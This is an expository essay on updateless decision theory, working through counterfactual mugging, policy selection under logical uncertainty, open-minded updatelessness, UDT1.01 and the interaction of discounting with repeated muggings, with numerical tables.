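| | Expected cost | Expected prize | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
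| Version A | 1/11 × 11/12 × $10 = $0.83 | 1/11 × 1/12 × $100 = $0.76 | refuse |
| Version B | 1/11 × 11/12 × $10 = $0.83 | 1/2 × 1/11 × $100 = $4.55 | pay |

In Version A, being willing to pay after ten heads wins the agent the prize only if tails follows those ten heads, which is unlikely. In Version B, the same willingness raises the agent's chance of a prize after any demonstration tosses, including those that made tails likely.

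Both rows use the same prior, and the agent never revises it. In Version A, it still chooses as if it had updated on the demonstration tosses but not on the final one. Demski and colleagues conclude that an agent using UDT 1.1 acts as if it had updated on information exactly when Omega's reasoning about the agent also takes that information into account. They want the same behaviour for logical facts. If a quick test suggests that the digit of pi is odd, the agent should use the result when Omega asks what it would do given the test, and ignore the result when Omega does.

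They state the general condition with a formula. Let φ be the statement that the agent will respond in a certain way to a certain observation, and let o range over all the observations it might make. Then

Eₚ[ u | φ ] = the sum over all o of p(o | φ) × Eₚ[ u | φ and o ]

Each term corresponds to one possible branch. If φ has almost no effect on the branches' probabilities or on utility outside the agent's own branch, only the term for that branch changes with the agent's choice. The agent then chooses just as an updateful agent would.

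### When a thought counts as an observation

Applying this formula to logical facts requires a list of possible observations, and thinking does not provide one the way a coin flip does with heads and tails. After an hour of thinking, an agent has slightly changed many of its probabilities and better understands which conclusions to draw from what it already believed. Demski and colleagues therefore treat the agent's complete set of beliefs as the observation, so a policy assigns an action to every set of beliefs the agent might arrive at.

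At any moment, a logical inductor assigns probabilities to only a finite number of sentences. A sentence that lists all those probabilities is far longer than any sentence on the list, so the inductor has no probability for it. An early inductor cannot weigh the belief states it might later reach if it has no probabilities for the sentences that describe them.

Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modification, Bayesian logical induction, that adds rules for these very long sentences. Under these rules, the inductor's later changes of belief count as Bayesian updates, which supplies the missing notion of an observation. The agent still needs sensible beliefs about statements of the form "my policy responds to this belief state with that action". Demski and colleagues suggest two further constraints that might help. One requires the expected value of A + B to equal the expected value of A plus the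 expected value of B. The other, proposed by Martín Soto, requires an agent that believes a general claim to believe its individual instances to the same extent, however long the sentences are. The claim that these constraints would suffice is a conjecture. Soto and Demski earlier produced a version of UDT for logically uncertain agents, but Demski and colleagues do not think it is very good.

### Choosing a policy after a little thought

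A more practical approach is to let the agent think for a limited time before it chooses a policy. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski 2017), an agent that can run a logical inductor for n steps chooses its policy at a much earlier step, f(n). If f(n) is log₂ n, an agent with a million steps available chooses after about 20. The policy is a program that takes the inductor's beliefs at step n as input and outputs an action, so the later thinking still affects what the agent does.

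In the pi version of the mugging, this agent learns to pay as long as the digit is too hard to compute by stage f(n). A slower-growing f makes it pay for easier digits too, because the policy then comes from an earlier stage. But the agent also takes longer to reach reasonable policies, because it initially gives weight to crazier possibilities. Demski regards this as a real trade-off, and he calls the method a dirty trick because it doesn't specify how to choose f. One reply to his post says that an agent that chooses its policy too early can hand control to beings that nobody thinks exist, while one that chooses too late can miss chances to cooperate.

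An agent also has a reason to choose early when others are predicting it. A reply to Chris Leong's *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* (2018) points out that even a predictor with little computing power can know what the agent will do if the agent chooses early. Suppose the predictor in DiGiovanni's game with two boxes has less time to think than the agent, so the agent can work out exactly what the predictor did. If the agent decides after working this out, it takes both boxes, and the predictor, expecting this, leaves out the $1 million. If the agent instead chooses its policy at a stage that the predictor can reproduce, the predictor responds to that policy, so the better policy is to leave the small sum and get the $1 million.

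No choice of f solves a puzzle that Demski calls Troll Bridge, in which a troll blows up a bridge if and only if the agent crosses it as a random experiment. According to a proof sketch that Demski had not checked in detail, the agent eventually finds an argument that crossing is bad and never crosses from then on. A slower f only postpones this. Adding stages does not remove the need to choose f. *Predictable Exploration*, a forerunner of the proposal, considers an agent that decides how to decide how to decide, but such an agent must still rely on some earliest stage to make the first decision. The proposal also leaves the agent stuck with the policy it chose, even if more thought would reveal a better one.

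Two years later, Demski was more doubtful about the whole approach. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (Demski, 2019) describes thinking longer as a kind of updating, which UDT is supposed to avoid. An early self could choose the policy of waiting until it has thought more, but it will do so only if it realises how poor its beliefs are, and logical induction does not guarantee that it will. When two such agents meet, each wants to settle its policy first, which leads to what Demski calls "a race to make the most uninformed decision". He still thought that an agent should be updateless about ordinary facts, but being updateless about logical facts no longer seemed to make sense to him, though he was uncomfortable with treating the two so differently. He suggested that agents might instead learn to be updateless, by getting the right answers in problems such as Omega's without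 being tied to a fixed prior.

### Revising the prior

An agent could also choose its policy from its starting point, but with a corrected prior. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, propose this for agents that discover a possibility they had never thought of. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have had at the start, given everything it can now conceive of, and follows the policy that is best under that prior, while a closed-minded agent keeps to its old plan. This is not updating, because the agent does not condition on what it has seen since the start.

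The example is a game of Chicken in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. The other driver moves first and can predict what Alice will do. If he swerves and Alice keeps going, she gets 0. If he keeps going, she gets −1 if she swerves and −10 if they crash. Since he will swerve if he expects her to keep going, Alice plans never to swerve. Then she sees him keep going, and it occurs to her for the first time that some drivers are crazy and never swerve, whatever they predict.

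If the revised prior gives the crazy type probability q, a policy of never swerving is worth −10q, because a normal driver gives way to it. A policy of swerving is worth −1, because a normal driver keeps going when Alice is going to swerve. The open-minded Alice therefore swerves if q is above 1/10. An updateful Alice would swerve regardless of q, because she has already seen the other driver keep going.

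An open-minded agent can be exploited. A normal driver who knows that Alice will swerve once she thinks of crazy drivers can keep going to make her think of them. Macé and colleagues prove that an agent can't always both follow the best policy by its revised prior and avoid this kind of exploitation. They prefer following the best policy. They leave open how their approach should handle logical uncertainty, and whether agents should also be open-minded about their values.

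LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* uses the term more broadly, for any theory that lets some of an agent's probabilities change without fully updating on the evidence. Demski defended the idea in this sense in 2024. He imagined an agent whose prior gives a 50 per cent chance that it will live in Lizard World, where lizards richly reward anyone with an updateful policy, and a 50 per cent chance that it will live on Earth, where it will meet Omega. A policy of paying Omega is worth $45 on Earth, and the two worlds are equally likely, so the agent refuses to pay if the lizards' reward is more than $45. It refuses even after a lifetime on Earth without seeing a lizard. No-mega raised the same difficulty, but Demski adds that an agent needs a broad prior to learn, and that such a prior is likely to contain many worlds like Lizard World.

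Demski therefore considered a condition he called eventual learning. At time t, the agent chooses using the beliefs it had at an earlier time f(t), which grows without limit as t increases. The agent is therefore updateless about recent discoveries but eventually updates on them. Demski offered the condition to show how easily an agent with a fixed prior can fail to learn, though he did not endorse it outright.

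A critic replied that UDT already handles the useful kind of learning. Suppose one envelope contains $100, opening the other leads to a loss of $10,000, and a long calculation would reveal which is which. An agent with a fixed prior does the calculation if it has time and opens the right envelope. If it has no time, it leaves both alone, because opening one at random would lose $4,950 on average. This is a good answer when the agent's early beliefs correctly connect the result of the calculation with the contents of the envelopes. In Lizard World, however, the agent's early beliefs give it a bad reason to ignore what it has learned.

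### The latest self that could still commit

UDT1.01, a version of the theory that the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor developed in 2024, does not have one standpoint for everything. The agent divides the effects of its choice into three kinds and consults a different self about each:

- For effects on the future, it uses its present beliefs.
- For effects on its own past, such as those of a prediction that someone made about it, it uses the beliefs of the past self that expected to be affected.
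- For effects on other branches, as in counterfactual mugging, it uses the beliefs of the latest self that did not yet know which branch it would be in.

The second and third rules both select the latest self that could still have committed the agent to a choice and had not yet seen the effects. A later self would consider the matter settled. An earlier one would prefer to leave the decision to a successor, whose choice can depend on more information. For example, an agent that must bet $1 at even odds on the parity of a digit of pi breaks even on average if it chooses now, but wins every time if it computes the digit first. The self in the other branch would not work, because it cannot bind the agent and there may be no fact about what the agent would believe if pi were different.

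In the pi version, the agent consults the beliefs it had just before it computed the digit. By then it understood Omega's rules well, so it pays for a good reason and not because of an arbitrary early price. The agent can override this commitment if the stakes turn out to be far larger than its earlier self imagined. It also gives separate weight to early commitments that have an effect in themselves, as when an opponent can see a commitment but cannot predict what a later self would choose without it.

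This rule comes closest to a usable answer, but it needs a clear moment when the agent learns the fact. If the evidence about a digit builds up gradually, the agent would pay if it used its beliefs from when it was 90 per cent confident and refuse if it used its beliefs from when it was 92 per cent confident, but it doesn't know the digit at either moment. Diffractor had also not yet found a way to combine the rule with a logical inductor.

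### Whether updatelessness gives up information

Soto objects that every updateless agent must decide in advance whether to let its actions depend on a piece of information. Doing so allows the agent to respond well to what it learns, but can also allow others to exploit it. No rule gives the right answer for every prior. Where the agent chooses not to update, it gives up the long-run guarantees that come with learning. Two updateless agents with different priors may also settle on conflicting policies, and neither will learn to resolve the conflict.

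Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose early work on decision theory prompted Dai's, disputes this description. In his view, an updateless agent learns by reacting to new information in the way its past self would have wanted. It never has a reason to stay ignorant, because learning something cannot lead it to act against its own earlier plans. Soto agrees that a policy can use new information, but objects that an agent with a bad prior may choose a policy that doesn't.

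Yudkowsky's reply is convincing for an agent whose prior covers everything it might learn, as in Dai's example of drawing balls from an urn. For logical facts, the reply assumes an early self that knows how to use the results of calculations it can't yet do, and we don't yet have one. *Updateless Decision Theory* lists two critical posts from 2025 in which Cole Wyeth raised similar worries. He argued that existing versions of UDT test the limits of Bayesianism and even of consistency, then discussed the pitfalls of building agents that follow UDT.

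### Later beliefs with earlier weights

All these proposals except a completely fixed prior consult a later or better-informed self. If the agent discounts hyperbolically, a later self is also less patient. By day 25 the agent has had 25 more days to think than on day 0, but after day 21 it prefers the smaller reward. Valued from day 25, the 100 is worth 100/6 = 16.7 and the 150 is worth 150/11 = 13.6, so an agent that uses that day's utility function takes the 100.

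Suppose now that the 150 arrives on day 35 only if a distant digit of pi is odd, while the 100 on day 30 is still certain. On day 0 the agent has not yet checked its program for computing the digit, and its poor early beliefs give the digit a 50% chance of being odd whatever the program prints. On day 25 the program finishes and prints "odd". The agent has checked the program by then, so it is certain that the digit is odd.

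| Beliefs | Discount weights | Value of the 100 | Value of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| day 0 | day 0 | 3.23 | 2.08 | take the 100 |
| day 0 | day 25 | 16.7 | 6.8 | take the 100 |
| day 25 | day 25 | 16.7 | 13.6 | take the 100 |
| day 25 | day 0 | 3.23 | 4.17 | wait |

The agent waits only if it combines its day-25 beliefs with its day-0 weights. If it uses its day-0 beliefs and weights, it ignores a calculation it has good reason to trust. If it uses its day-25 beliefs and weights, it trusts the calculation but is too impatient to wait. A better day-0 self would not have needed the combination, because it could have adopted the policy of waiting if a reliable program printed "odd".

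Formally, the agent can use two standpoints, weighting utility as it did on day 0 and judging probabilities by its day-25 beliefs. It takes the action a with the highest E₂₅[ u₀ | π(o) = a ], where E₂₅ is the expected value under those beliefs. The day-0 weights are easy to store because they follow a short formula, 1/(1 + date), which a later self can still apply. Early ignorance is harder to reconstruct, but the agent doesn't need to do so in this example.

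In counterfactual mugging, an agent may need to act at one time using beliefs from a second and discount weights from a third. Suppose Omega uses a digit of pi and asks for the $10 on day 30, and the prize would come 150 days later. The agent understands Omega's rules properly by day 20 and computes the digit on day 25. If it uses its beliefs from day 30, it refuses because it knows the digit. If it uses both beliefs and weights from day 20, it also refuses, because paying is worth −0.14. If it uses beliefs from day 20 and weights from day 0, paying is worth 0.11, so it pays.

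Under eventual learning, the standpoint for beliefs keeps moving forward so that the agent can stop giving weight to Lizard World. The standpoint for discounting can't safely move with it, even if it lags further and further behind. Suppose the agent on day t uses the discount weights of day t/2, and the later reward is 125 instead of 150. On day 0, waiting is worth 3.47 and the 100 is worth 3.23, so the agent plans to wait. On day 30, it uses the weights of day 15, which make the 100 worth 6.25 and waiting worth 5.95, so it takes the 100. If the weights stay at day 0 while the beliefs move, the agent changes its plans only because of what it has learned.

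UDT1.01 leads to the same separation between beliefs and weights. The choice between the 100 and the 150 affects only the future, so the agent should use its present beliefs. If it also used its present weights, it would take the 100. Consulting the latest self that could still have bound the agent would hardly help, because on day 29 that self values the 100 at 50 and the 150 at only 21.4.

### Which part is belief and which is value

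Separating the standpoints requires knowing which numbers are probabilities and which belong to the utility function. An agent's choices do not always show this, because expected utility depends only on the product of probability and utility. One participant in a discussion of UDT could make sense of an agent's prior over worlds only as part of its utility function, a measure of how much the agent cares about each world. On that view, taking beliefs from one day and utility from another would combine two parts of what the agent cares about.

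Whether it does harm to evaluate a plan from a later day can depend on whether the discount weights are part of the agent's beliefs or its preferences. Sozou's agent also starts with the weights 1/(1 + delay), but they are its chances of survival, which improve as it stays alive. On day 25 its chance of living to day 30 is 26/31, and its chance of living to day 35 is 26/36. The 100 on day 30 is then worth 83.9 and the 150 on day 35 is worth 108.3, so it waits. Because its weights are beliefs, it should update them on day 25 along with its other beliefs. An agent that is simply impatient starts with the same weights but should keep using those from day 0 if it wants to keep its plan.

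The agent might instead treat its values as another thing to learn about. It would then keep a single utility function that depends on which values turn out to be right, and its later impatience could count as evidence. But the hyperbolic agent knew on day 0 that it would be impatient on day 30, so its impatience is not new evidence. If it gives the day-0 and day-30 weights an even chance of being right, taking the 100 scores 51.6 on average and waiting scores 14.6. This assumes each self gives utility on its own day a weight of 1. If the weights are instead scaled so that the difference between the two rewards is the same size under both sets, the options tie.

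Even informative evidence about values may not help an updateless agent. Demski gives the example of an agent that is unsure whether puppies or rainbows are valuable. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are valuable, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if puppies are. The agent gives each possibility an even chance and will find out which is true before it acts. Making whatever turns out to be valuable then scores 95 on average, while always making rainbows scores 50. Now suppose that, under either set of values, what the agent would have made in the other case matters just as much as what it actually makes. Always making rainbows then scores 200 if rainbows are valuable and 0 if puppies are, an average of 100, while making whatever turns out to be valuable still averages 95. The agent therefore makes rainbows even after learning that only puppies are valuable.

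An agent can also be unsure what its own utility function implies. If the day-0 agent had misjudged 150/36 as less than 100/31, it would have planned to take the 100. Correcting the mistake on day 25 would lead it to wait, and this would improve its beliefs about u₀ without changing its values. Adopting the day-25 weights can't be such a correction, because no calculation with the day-0 weights produces them. The distinction is less clear for someone who cares about whatever she would care about after careful reflection. If she changes her mind about how much her old age matters, she may have worked out what her earlier values implied, or she may have replaced them.

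## Paying now for the sake of future cases

An agent that has computed a digit of pi and found it odd has a reason to refuse Omega's request for $10. But Omega may come back next week with a digit the agent hasn't computed, and the agent would like to be the kind of agent that pays in that case. The agent could therefore try to get the benefits of updateless choice without consulting any earlier beliefs, by revising its beliefs in the usual way, caring about future muggings, and paying today for their sake.

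### Commitment from now on

Suppose the agent knows that one digit is odd and gives the next digit an even chance of being odd. If it commits to paying in a mugging that depends on the next digit, it gains 45 units in expectation, whereas committing to pay in one that depends on the known digit only loses 10 units. An updating agent that can rewrite itself will therefore commit to paying in every mugging whose coin or digit it doesn't yet know, and leave itself free to refuse in the others.

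Garrabrant turned this observation into a general argument in 2016. He used "son of X" for the agent that an agent of type X would turn itself into if it could. In his argument, an agent has little computing power now and will have more later. It uses what it has now to choose a policy that covers every way the harder calculations might turn out, as in Demski's policy selection. A single program that performs those calculations and acts on the results is such a policy. Being updateless about logical facts therefore amounts to letting a limited agent choose the program that a more powerful agent will run. Any agent that gains computing power over time and can rewrite itself also chooses the program its more powerful later version will run, so that version is both its son and its updateless counterpart.

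Soto agrees that building a son amounts to committing to a policy for the whole future. An agent that maximises expected value by its current beliefs will build a son identical to itself only if it is already completely updateless. Soto doubts that real agents will end up like this, because they are more like collections of heuristics and because it is unclear how a person's present state of mind could settle what to do in every later situation. For example, a player can plan a move in a board game and then discover that the rules don't allow it. Soto expects a looser arrangement, in which a small part of the agent learns slowly and recommends policies, while a larger part carries them out. Such an agent might pay Omega for a long time before the small part stopped recommending it.

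When a discounting agent rewrites itself, it locks in its current discount weights along with its current beliefs. Committing from now on is therefore the same as following rule (b) with the day of the commitment as the standpoint.

How many muggings the commitment covers depends on the agent's decision theory. A causal agent expects to gain from committing only if it does so before Omega examines it. If Omega scanned the agent last year and uses that scan in every round, a causal agent that commits today expects to gain nothing, even on coins Omega won't toss for years. An evidential agent that regards its commitment as correlated with the scan still expects to gain 45 units for every coin whose result it hasn't seen.

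A commitment can't affect what happened before it was made. One reply to Garrabrant objected that an agent that changes itself to preserve its values will still ignore any alternative that was available only before the change. Demski and colleagues accept a similar limit in their work on self-trust, where they consider only problems in which a self-modifying action can't alter an action the agent has already taken.

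### The repeated mugging

Suppose Omega plays one round at regular intervals, with the usual stakes and a new coin or digit each time. The cost and the prize come in the same round. The agent discounts utility by a factor of δ per round, so utility in the next round counts δ times as much as utility in this one. The first coin has landed heads, and Omega asks for its $10. If the agent refuses, Omega will never play with it again.

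An updating agent knows that it can't win today's prize. But each later round is worth 45 units in expectation to an agent that pays, so paying is worth

−10 + 45δ + 45δ² + 45δ³ + … = −10 + 45δ/(1 − δ)

Refusing is worth 0, so the agent pays if 45δ/(1 − δ) is at least 10, which requires δ to be at least 2/11, or about 0.18. It faces the same comparison in later rounds, so it is right to expect to pay in those too. An agent that discounts by a factor of 0.95 per day meets the condition if the rounds are no more than 33 days apart.

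Before the first toss, an updateless agent assigns a value of 45/(1 − δ) to the policy of always paying. Each round adds a positive amount to that value, so the agent pays at any positive δ. Discounting could make it refuse only if the prize came later than the request, as in the mugging with a delayed prize.

The gap between the two agents widens as Omega's offer gets worse. For a cost c and a prize P, the updating agent pays only when its discount factor exceeds 2c/(P + c), while the updateless agent pays whenever P is larger than c.

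| Cost | Prize | Expected value of a round | Lowest δ at which the updating agent pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 495 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 100 | 45 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 20 | 5 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.5 | 0.95 |

The threshold also rises if today's stakes are unusually high. Suppose Omega asks for $1,000 today, with a prize of $10,000, and all later rounds have the usual stakes. The later rounds then justify paying only if δ is at least 0.957. In one discussion of counterfactual mugging, a participant imagined losing a hand so that Omega would have saved their life if the coin had landed the other way. Few people expect to face that choice often enough for the later cases to make up for losing the hand.

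The length of the penalty also matters, especially for hyperbolic agents. Suppose the rounds are 30 days apart and Omega stays away for a fixed number of rounds after a refusal. An exponential agent with a factor of 0.95 per day pays if Omega would stay away for two rounds. For an agent with weights 1/(1 + delay in days), the next round is worth 45/31 = 1.45 units today, and Omega would have to stay away for about 465 rounds, or 38 years, before the missed rounds were worth 10 units today.

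If both sides know which round will be the last, there is no reason to pay in that round, so there is none in the round before it, and so on back to the first. The reason to wait disappeared in the same way in the repeated choice between 100 and 180. An uncertain end weakens the reason to pay but need not remove it. If there is always the same chance of another round, one multiplies δ by that chance and compares the result with 2/11.

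Everything so far depends on Omega tossing a new coin each time. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) describes an Omega that returns every week forever but always uses the result of the same toss. With the stakes used here and δ = 0.95, a policy of always paying was worth 900 units before the toss. Once the agent has seen heads, it expects to lose 200 units by following the policy and never to win a prize. An updateless agent with an even prior keeps paying every week. An updating agent stops as soon as it sees the coin, however much it cares about the future, because it expects only further requests for payment. Committing to a policy from then on doesn't help, because no future request depends on a toss the agent hasn't seen. The same holds if Omega uses the same digit of pi every time.

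### Telling today's case from later ones

The threshold of 2/11 also depends on Omega refusing to play again, which nothing in Nesov's original game supports. Omega pays in a given round if the agent would have handed over the money in that round, so a predictor good enough to recognise an agent that refuses today but pays from tomorrow would still award the later prizes. With δ = 0.95, the agent that has just seen heads values its policies as follows.

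| Policy | Value after heads in the first round |
|---|---|
| pay in every round | 845 |
| refuse today, pay in every later round | 855 |
| refuse in every round | 0 |

Refusing today and paying in every later round is worth exactly 10 units more than paying in every round, whatever the discount factor δ is. Greater patience raises the value of both policies by the same amount, so it never gives the agent a reason to pay today. If the agent can bind itself, it refuses the present request and commits to paying from the next round on.

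If the agent can't bind itself, it does much worse. When the next coin lands heads, that round is now the present one, so the agent again prefers to refuse now and pay later. Omega foresees this and awards no prizes. The agent is like the one with the sliding horizon, which always planned to stop at the next step. It would give up as much as 855 units today for a device that made it pay from the next round on.

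The agent could instead use a device that binds it for one round at a time, before each toss, and collect the same prizes. This has an advantage when the agent is still learning. Demski and colleagues point out that an agent can't learn how good a permanent change to itself is, because it would never finish observing the consequences. Alternatively, a permanent commitment could include conditions, such as paying only until Omega fails to award a prize it owes.

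An updating agent might pay today without any threat from Omega if it can't separate today's choice from its later ones. Suppose paying today raises its probability of paying in each later round by r. An evidential agent counts this as a reason to pay, and it pays if

45 × r × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 10

At r = 1, the minimum δ is again 2/11. It rises to 0.69 at r = 0.1 and to 0.957 at r = 0.01. A patient agent therefore needs only a weak link between paying today and paying later. With δ = 0.95, paying today has to make later payment just 1.2 percentage points more likely. A causal agent counts only the part of this link that paying today causes, for instance by forming a habit.

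In the discussion that included the example of the hand, participants disagreed about how strong this link is likely to be. One side held that a learning agent always handles a new problem by generalising from similar ones, so it never meets a mugging in complete isolation. On this view, an agent with no relevant experience might do anything, and one could hardly call its choice right or wrong. The other side replied that one can learn about Omega from reliable witnesses without having played before, and that the difficulty was explaining why one should pay in the present mugging, not in future ones. The appeal to generalisation explains why many agents would pay. But it treats winning later prizes as the reason to pay $10 today, and an agent that knew today's case was its last would have no such reason.

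*Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes two types of problem. In the first, an agent that chooses from an earlier standpoint does better in the situation it is actually in. In the second, which includes counterfactual mugging, the gains go to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes in. Omega's threat never to return turns a problem of the second type into one of the first, because an agent that pays can expect to collect the later prizes itself. One comment on the post rightly argues that an agent should accept an offer today to become something that pays in tomorrow's mugging. But it doesn't follow, as the comment concludes, that consistency requires full updatelessness, because the agent has no similar reason to accept an offer to become something that pays over a toss it has already seen.

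How much an agent loses by refusing a few muggings before it starts to pay depends on δ. Judged before the first toss, an agent that refuses in the first n rounds and pays from then on gets a fraction δⁿ of what an updateless agent would get.

| δ | Share kept after refusing once | Share kept after refusing ten times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 60% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 90% |

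In the comments on his post, Demski suggests a compromise in which an agent might accept such offers a limited number of times, or in some fraction of cases. It would then get some of the benefits of updateless choice without sacrificing too much in any one branch. A critic replied that the agent still has to choose in each case, because it can't both update and not update in the same one. Discounting adds a difficulty about when to refuse. With δ = 0.95, refusing in the first round loses 45 units, as judged before the first toss, and refusing in the eleventh loses 27. An agent that must refuse sometimes should therefore do so late, but an updating agent always wants to refuse the request it is facing now.

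### Discounting and the value of learning

The agent in these examples knows that Omega keeps its word. A real agent would have to find out, and the cost of finding out comes before the benefit. Suppose the agent gives probability q to Omega being honest, and otherwise Omega takes the money and never awards a prize. Before each toss, the agent can bind itself to pay on heads. The first tails then reveals the truth, since an honest Omega will hand over $100. If it does, the agent expects 45 units in every later round, and if it doesn't, the agent stops playing. A heads costs 10 units and teaches the agent nothing, so the test is worthwhile if

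q × (100 + 45δ/(1 − δ)) ≥ 10

An agent that cares only about the present round needs q to be at least 10 per cent. This minimum falls to 6.9 per cent at δ = 0.5, 1.0 per cent at δ = 0.95, and 0.2 per cent at δ = 0.99. An impatient agent therefore skips tests that a patient one would run, and may never discover that Omega is honest. For the same reason, an exponential discounter eventually stops experimenting with Lattimore and Hutter's slot machines.

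Impatience also reduces the value of any guarantee that holds only in the long run, such as those of logical induction. Suppose a theorem ensures that an agent will act well in every round after the first hundred. Those later rounds carry 0.6 per cent of the total weight at δ = 0.95, 37 per cent at 0.99, and 90 per cent at 0.999. One proposed response to Garrabrant's argument was to run a logical inductor for long enough before it chooses a policy, then prove that the policy does well on problems far enough in the future. An agent with δ = 0.95 gives almost no weight to those problems.

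Researchers can avoid this difficulty by studying what happens as δ approaches 1. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, takes this approach. One first rescales total utility so that it doesn't grow without limit:

(1 − δ) × (u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …)

Here uₙ is the utility received n rounds from now, so the expression is a weighted average of utility per round. An agent can learn a set of environments if there is a way to choose a policy for each δ so that, in every environment in the set, the policy's shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero as δ approaches 1. A fixed number of early mistakes doesn't prevent learning, provided their effects don't last, because the early rounds carry less and less of the weight as δ grows.

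This result concerns a series of ever more patient agents, and it guarantees little for an agent whose δ is fixed at 0.95. It also can't distinguish an agent that pays Omega in every round from one that refuses in the first round and pays from the second. Judged before the first toss, their average utilities differ by 45 × (1 − δ), which is 2.25 at δ = 0.95 and 0.045 at δ = 0.999. The difference disappears as δ approaches 1, although the unrescaled loss is still 45 units. An agent could therefore pass this test of learning and still refuse to pay in the mugging it currently faces.

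A more patient agent does not always have more reason to experiment, either. Suppose an untried action has a 5 per cent chance of adding one unit to every later round and a 10 per cent chance of subtracting one. The expected loss is twice the expected gain, and both grow in proportion to δ/(1 − δ), so a more patient agent has more reason to avoid the action. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* notes that exploring may be irrational in a world that might contain deadly traps, which is why theorists often assume that there are none. It proposes studying updateless agents under the similar assumption that events in one branch have only a limited effect on other branches. Omega's endless use of a single coin violates that assumption, and Demski concedes that nothing in reality rules such cases out.

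### Keeping the other branch in the account

Kosoy has also developed a way of updating that leads an agent to pay today even if there are no later rounds. In her framework, infra-Bayesianism, the agent considers a set of possible environments and picks the policy whose worst result across the set is best. When it observes something, it revises each environment as usual but also keeps two numbers for each one. The first is the probability of reaching the present situation in that environment, and the second is the utility expected from the branches that did not occur, multiplied by their probability.

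Two environments can represent a single round of counterfactual mugging. In the first, Omega has predicted that the agent will pay, and in the second, that it will refuse. To exclude false predictions, the agent receives an unlimited reward whenever Omega is wrong, so a wrong prediction is never the worst case. After heads, both environments keep a weight of ½, the probability of having reached this point. The first also keeps ½ × 100 = 50 units from the tails branch, and the second keeps 0.

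| Action after heads | Omega predicted payment | Omega predicted refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay | 50 − ½ × 10 = 45 | unlimited | 45 |
| refuse | unlimited | 0 | 0 |

The agent pays, whatever the value of δ. If it had discarded the 50 units when it saw heads and counted the present branch at its full probability, the worst case for paying would have been −10 and it would have refused. The agent updates its beliefs about the world, but it chooses as an updateless agent would because it keeps the other branch in its calculation. Caring about later rounds can't replace counting that branch, because the 50 units are not in any later round.

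Even an updateless agent pays Omega only when its prior leaves the result of the toss uncertain. If its prior gives heads probability 1, it refuses, just as an updating agent does. The agent's designer chooses that prior, and may be an updating agent that wants a better successor. The designer gains nothing from making its successor pay over tosses whose results the designer already knows, so it will include those results in the prior. The successor then pays in every later mugging with a fresh coin, but refuses in the one that was under way when the designer built it. In the repeated game, it makes the same choices as an updating agent that refuses today and commits to paying from tomorrow.
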